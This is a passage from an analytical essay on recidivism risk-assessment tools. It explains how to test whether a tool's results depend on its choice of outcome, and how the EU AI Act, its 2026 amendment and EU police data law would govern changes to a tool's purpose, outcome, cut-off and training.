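2. Train a model on each outcome, using the same people, facts and method.
3. Select the same number of people with each model.
4. Report how many people every model selects, how many enter or leave when the outcome changes, and how those groups differ in age, race and other relevant respects.

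The order matters because an agency that sees the results first could pick whichever outcome selects the group it wants. Watson-Daniels and colleagues searched for the mix of outcomes that would select the most black patients, and found it was 95 per cent illness and 5 per cent cost. That mix still captured each outcome reasonably well, but an agency could use the same search to exclude a group.

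Counting the people who enter and leave the top group also gives more information than comparing percentages. In the hospital experiment, the top 3 per cent of the test data held about 1,000 records. Switching from total cost to chronic conditions increased the number belonging to black patients from about 141 to 267, so at least 126 records in the group were replaced. The total could be much higher, because some white patients may also have replaced other white patients.

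Pennsylvania's sentencing commission could have published this comparison when it switched from rearrest to reconviction, since it had data on both. The US Justice Department could compare PATTERN scores with and without returns to custody for technical violations.

The test can show how much the results depend on the choice of outcome, but not which outcome is right. A person's result may also stay the same across outcomes because they all share the same bias, as when heavy policing raises the chances of rearrest, reconviction and return to prison. The hospital researchers could compare bills and diagnoses with blood tests. A sentencing agency has no similar way to check an individual's offending, so it should not treat agreement between its models as proof that a high score is correct.

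## The EU AI Act: fixing a system's intended purpose by law

Comparing outcomes helps an agency only if it has first written down what its score is for. EU law requires the developers of some AI systems to do this, and many of their other duties depend on what they write. The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) bans a few uses of AI, but most of its duties concern systems it classes as high-risk, which include tools that estimate whether someone will reoffend. Most of those duties have not yet taken effect, so anyone interpreting them still has to work from the text.

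### Purpose as a legal object

The Act distinguishes providers from deployers. A provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and supplies it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. A probation service that builds and uses its own tool is both a provider and a deployer.

The "intended purpose" is the use the provider intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use". The instructions, technical documentation and advertising help define it. If the Act applied in Wisconsin, equivant's later description of COMPAS as an aid to sentencing would help define the tool's intended purpose.

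Before a reoffending tool goes into use, its provider must itself check that the tool meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The provider must repeat this "conformity assessment" after a "substantial modification", which is a change to the system "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the purpose the provider assessed.

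The provider must also keep technical documentation that covers the system's purpose and "what the system is designed to optimise for", which for a reoffending tool should include the recorded outcome. The provider must state its assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent", so a developer that trains a tool on arrests would have to write down that arrests stand in for offences. The provider must also explain why its performance metrics are appropriate and declare the tool's accuracy in the instructions. The data must be relevant to the intended purpose and suit the place where deployers will use the system. This would be hard to show if the tool's weights were calculated from data on Swedish prisoners and applied to Dutch suspects.

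The provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it operates. The Act sets no interval for retesting, whereas Pennsylvania's rules require revalidation every three years. The Commission was supposed to impose a template for monitoring plans, but an amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by September 2027.

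### Reoffending tools and the ban on profiling alone

Since February 2025 the Act has banned systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on personality traits. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their behaviour. Software that calculates a COMPAS, PATTERN or OxRec score profiles people in this sense.

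An exception would probably exempt these tools from the ban. It covers systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in crime, where that assessment already rests on "objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity". This wording fits a police investigation better than a forecast, because a conviction is a verifiable fact about a past crime, while the score estimates the risk of a future one.

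The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, nonetheless treat a conviction, or detention on suspicion, as a sufficient factual basis. They list tools for probation officers, prisons and criminal courts as high-risk, not banned. The Dutch Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid put more weight on the human part of the exception, concluding that OxRec was lawful in this respect because the officer's final judgement does not rest on profiling alone. On that reasoning, the tool's legality depends on officers exercising real judgement, and the Inspectorate doubted whether the probation service encouraged them to.

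But human judgement does not take a tool out of the high-risk class. The European Commission reasons that a person's involvement cannot change what a system is for. A provider can normally claim an exemption for minor or preparatory tasks, such as checking that an officer has completed every field of a form, but not for a system that profiles people. An agency therefore could not avoid the Act's duties by arguing, as the Wisconsin court did when it upheld Loomis's sentence, that the score was not decisive.

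### Whether a simple formula counts as AI

All of this applies only if the tool is an "AI system", which the Act defines partly by its ability to infer from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions. The Dutch probation service told the Inspectorate that OxRec did not qualify because it does not keep learning. This argument is weak because, under the definition, a system "may" adapt after deployment but does not have to.

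The Inspectorate found that OxRec does infer. OxRec's developers calculated the weights from the records of prisoners whose later offending was known, using Cox regression, a statistical method from the 1970s for estimating patients' survival. The Inspectorate regarded this as machine learning. It reached the opposite conclusion about three tools for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences, including the widely used STATIC-99R, because people had devised their scoring rules.

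Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026), in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* ("What falls under the AI Act?"), find the first conclusion defensible but less certain than the Inspectorate suggests. With a classical method like Cox regression, a researcher decides which facts go into the model and how they combine, and the algorithm finds only the weights. A neural network can also find combinations, for instance that young people with many convictions form a separate risk group. A court could decide that only methods that find such combinations perform inference, which would exclude OxRec.

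But computer scientists also use the term machine learning for some methods that only find weights, such as a common type of spam filter. Bijlsma and colleagues observe that the label depends partly on the discipline and the aim. Statisticians traditionally use models to test explanations, while machine learning researchers use them to predict new cases, as OxRec does. The Commission's guidelines on the definition exclude very simple predictors, such as one that forecasts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average, but OxRec combines too many facts for a rule of thumb to replace it.

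They are more critical of how the Inspectorate separated OxRec from the other three tools. The Act's preamble excludes systems that follow rules set solely by people, but the exclusion seems meant for software such as a database filter that finds last month's customers. The developers of STATIC-99R looked for facts associated with sexual reoffending and gave them points, so data shaped its rules too.

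A broad reading of the Act's definition of an AI system could cover ordinary statistical methods in education and lending, while a narrow one would leave out scores that can affect a person's liberty, in a field the Act lists as high-risk. Bijlsma and colleagues do not choose between the two readings, and say the EU's Court of Justice will have to decide. For reoffending tools the broad reading seems better, because the narrow one would exclude many of the tools that courts and probation services use. Even on the broad reading, the definition requires a machine, so a worksheet that an official adds up on paper would fall outside the Act, while software applying the same points might be covered.

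### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The amendment postponed them because technical standards were late and many countries had not set up the authorities to enforce the duties.

| Date | What applies to reoffending tools |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The ban on predicting crime from profiling alone |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for tools first put into service from this date, and for older tools whose design changes significantly afterwards |
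| 2 August 2030 | High-risk duties for all older tools intended for public authorities |

The Inspectorate regards OxRec as a high-risk system and, because of the rule in the last row, expects most of the duties to apply to it only from 2030. According to the amendment's preamble, once one copy of a system has lawfully entered service before the deadline, other copies with the same design also get the longer period. A prison service could therefore adopt an existing tool in 2029 and have until August 2030 to comply.

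This arrangement gives agencies a reason not to update old tools. An agency that keeps using outdated weights has until 2030 to comply, while one that retrains its tool in 2028 may have to meet every requirement immediately, if retraining counts as a significant change in design. The Inspectorate wants the Dutch service to retrain OxRec regularly. The service could postpone the problem by finishing the first retraining before December 2027.

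### Testing the rules on four changes

Three of the examples below come from real tools, though the American ones are outside the Act's reach.

| Change | Example | Would the Act require a new assessment? |
|---|---|---|
| New use, same model | A probation tool used to decide prison terms | Yes if the tool was not high-risk before; otherwise arguable |
| Same use, new recorded outcome | Pennsylvania's switch from rearrest to reconviction | Probably, unless the provider had planned it |
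| Moved cut-off | PATTERN's wider low-risk category in 2022 | Depends on who sets the cut-off and which accuracy figures the provider declared |
| Retraining on new data | Refitting a model every year to recent arrests | Probably not, if the provider had planned it |

The Act is clearest when a new use makes an ordinary system high-risk. Suppose a company sells software that forecasts how many probation officers each district will need, and a probation service adapts it to score individual offenders. The service then takes on the provider's duties. Under the amended rules, the company must give the service technical documentation, tell it about known limitations and provide access for testing. The company is exempt only if it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system.

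The rule on changing a system's purpose doesn't cover a tool that was already high-risk, such as a supervision score that a court starts using to set prison terms. The court might still become the provider by making a substantial modification, which includes changes of purpose. But the definition refers to "a change to an AI system", and a judge who uses the same score for a different purpose has not changed the software. The Act's preamble supports the stricter view that a system with a new purpose is a new system, although a preamble is not binding by itself. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, so if those instructions exclude sentencing, the court breaches the Act whether or not it has become a provider.

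Changing the recorded outcome is harder to classify as a change of purpose. A provider could describe its tool as "estimating the risk of reoffending" before and after switching from rearrest to reconviction. The switch would then count as a substantial modification only if it affected compliance. It probably would, because the old accuracy figures and much of the documentation would no longer be correct. But the provider could argue that the new model meets every requirement as well as the old one did, and the definition leaves unclear whether "affected" means made worse or merely in need of checking. Either way, the provider must describe the change in its technical documentation. Pennsylvania's commission left its switch out of a published list of changes. Under the Act, an inspector could find such a switch in the technical documentation, but the public would have no general right to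 see it.

Whether a provider's declared accuracy still holds after a change of cut-off depends on which measure it declared. Lowering a cut-off produces more false positives but leaves the AUC unchanged, so a provider that had declared only the AUC could say that the tool was as accurate as before. If it had declared error rates at the old cut-off, its instructions would now be wrong.

The cut-off may also lie outside the system. For example, a court can redraw its release grid for the Public Safety Assessment without changing the scoring software. The Act requires public bodies to assess how their use of a high-risk system affects people's rights, and to update the assessment when the relevant facts change. That duty seems more likely than the rules on modification to apply when a cut-off changes, but it does not require the provider to retest the tool.

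Retraining is the easiest change to make without a new assessment, because a change that the provider planned in its original assessment is not a substantial modification. This rule is sensible, since requiring a full assessment for every update would discourage maintenance. But a model retrained on the same recorded outcome can still rank people differently if policing has changed, even when their behaviour has not. The provider's monitoring might reveal the new ranking, but if it used only arrest data, the change would look like an improvement.

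Official guidance does not yet resolve these cases. The Commission's draft guidelines only restate the ways another organisation can become a provider, and the Commission has promised separate guidelines with more detailed examples. Neither set of guidelines will bind the Court of Justice.

### Purpose limitation in police data law

EU data law also restricts changes of purpose, but it covers the purpose for which personal data is collected instead of the purpose of a system. A 2016 directive, which the AI Act leaves in force, governs personal data that police, criminal courts and other authorities use to deal with crime or carry out sentences. These authorities must collect the data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and must not use it in ways incompatible with those purposes. They may reuse it for another criminal justice purpose if the law authorises them to and the reuse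 is necessary and proportionate.

This can apply to a new use even when the software has not changed. Suppose a man tells a probation officer about his heroin habit so that she can arrange treatment, and a prosecutor later cites his answer as a reason for a longer sentence. Under the directive, the prosecutor needs a legal basis for the new use and must be able to show that it is necessary and proportionate. The AI Act might impose no further restriction if the tool's stated purpose covers both treatment and sentencing.

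The directive is much less useful against the other three changes. An agency that switches from rearrest to reconviction still uses criminal records to predict reoffending, and one that moves a cut-off may use the same data. The purpose of the processing is the same in each case, although different people are classed as high-risk.

A general description can also leave out the algorithm itself. The Inspectorate judged the Dutch probation service under the EU's general data protection law, which has a similar purpose rule and requires a written assessment of the privacy risks of profiling. The service's assessment covered its advisory work as a whole but did not mention OxRec or any other algorithm.

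### Whether a written purpose can be enforced

A sceptic could likewise argue that writing down a system's purpose under the AI Act does little to hold its goal fixed, because almost any metric could satisfy the wording. For example, a tool can serve the purpose of "assessing the risk of reoffending" by predicting arrests, convictions or returns to prison for missed appointments.

In its draft, the Commission tries to discourage such wording. It asks providers to leave "no ambiguity" about a system's scope and use, and treats a broadly described system as high-risk if it could foreseeably be put to a high-risk use. This gives a company selling general-purpose software a reason to be specific, but not the provider of a tool that predicts reoffending, which is high-risk anyway. Vague wording even helps that provider, because it makes later uses less likely to count as a change of purpose.

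Courts and inspectors need something written to compare with what an agency is doing. The Dutch Inspectorate could compare OxRec's code with the published formulas, and the probation service's use of the tool with the developers' original aim, because both the formulas and the aim had been written down.

This reply is persuasive, but it supports the detailed documentation more than the statement of purpose. An inspector can enforce little knowing only that a tool is for "public safety". If the inspector also knows that the tool counts missed appointments as reoffending, they can ask why that outcome is relevant to public safety, and the Act's rules on data and metrics provide a legal basis for the question. The strength of that basis is uncertain because the Act does not specify which recorded outcomes suit which purposes. The provider also makes the first assessment of its own tool, and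 each country decides to what extent it will fine public bodies.

A provider could state a narrower purpose, such as estimating the chance of a new conviction for violence within two years of release so that probation officers can decide whom to supervise intensively. It would then be hard to claim that using the score to set prison terms, or retraining the tool to predict any arrest, served the same purpose. A change in the score's cut-off or in policing could still go unnoticed. Companies have little reason to limit themselves this way, but a public agency can require such wording in the contract when it buys a tool, or adopt it when it builds its own.
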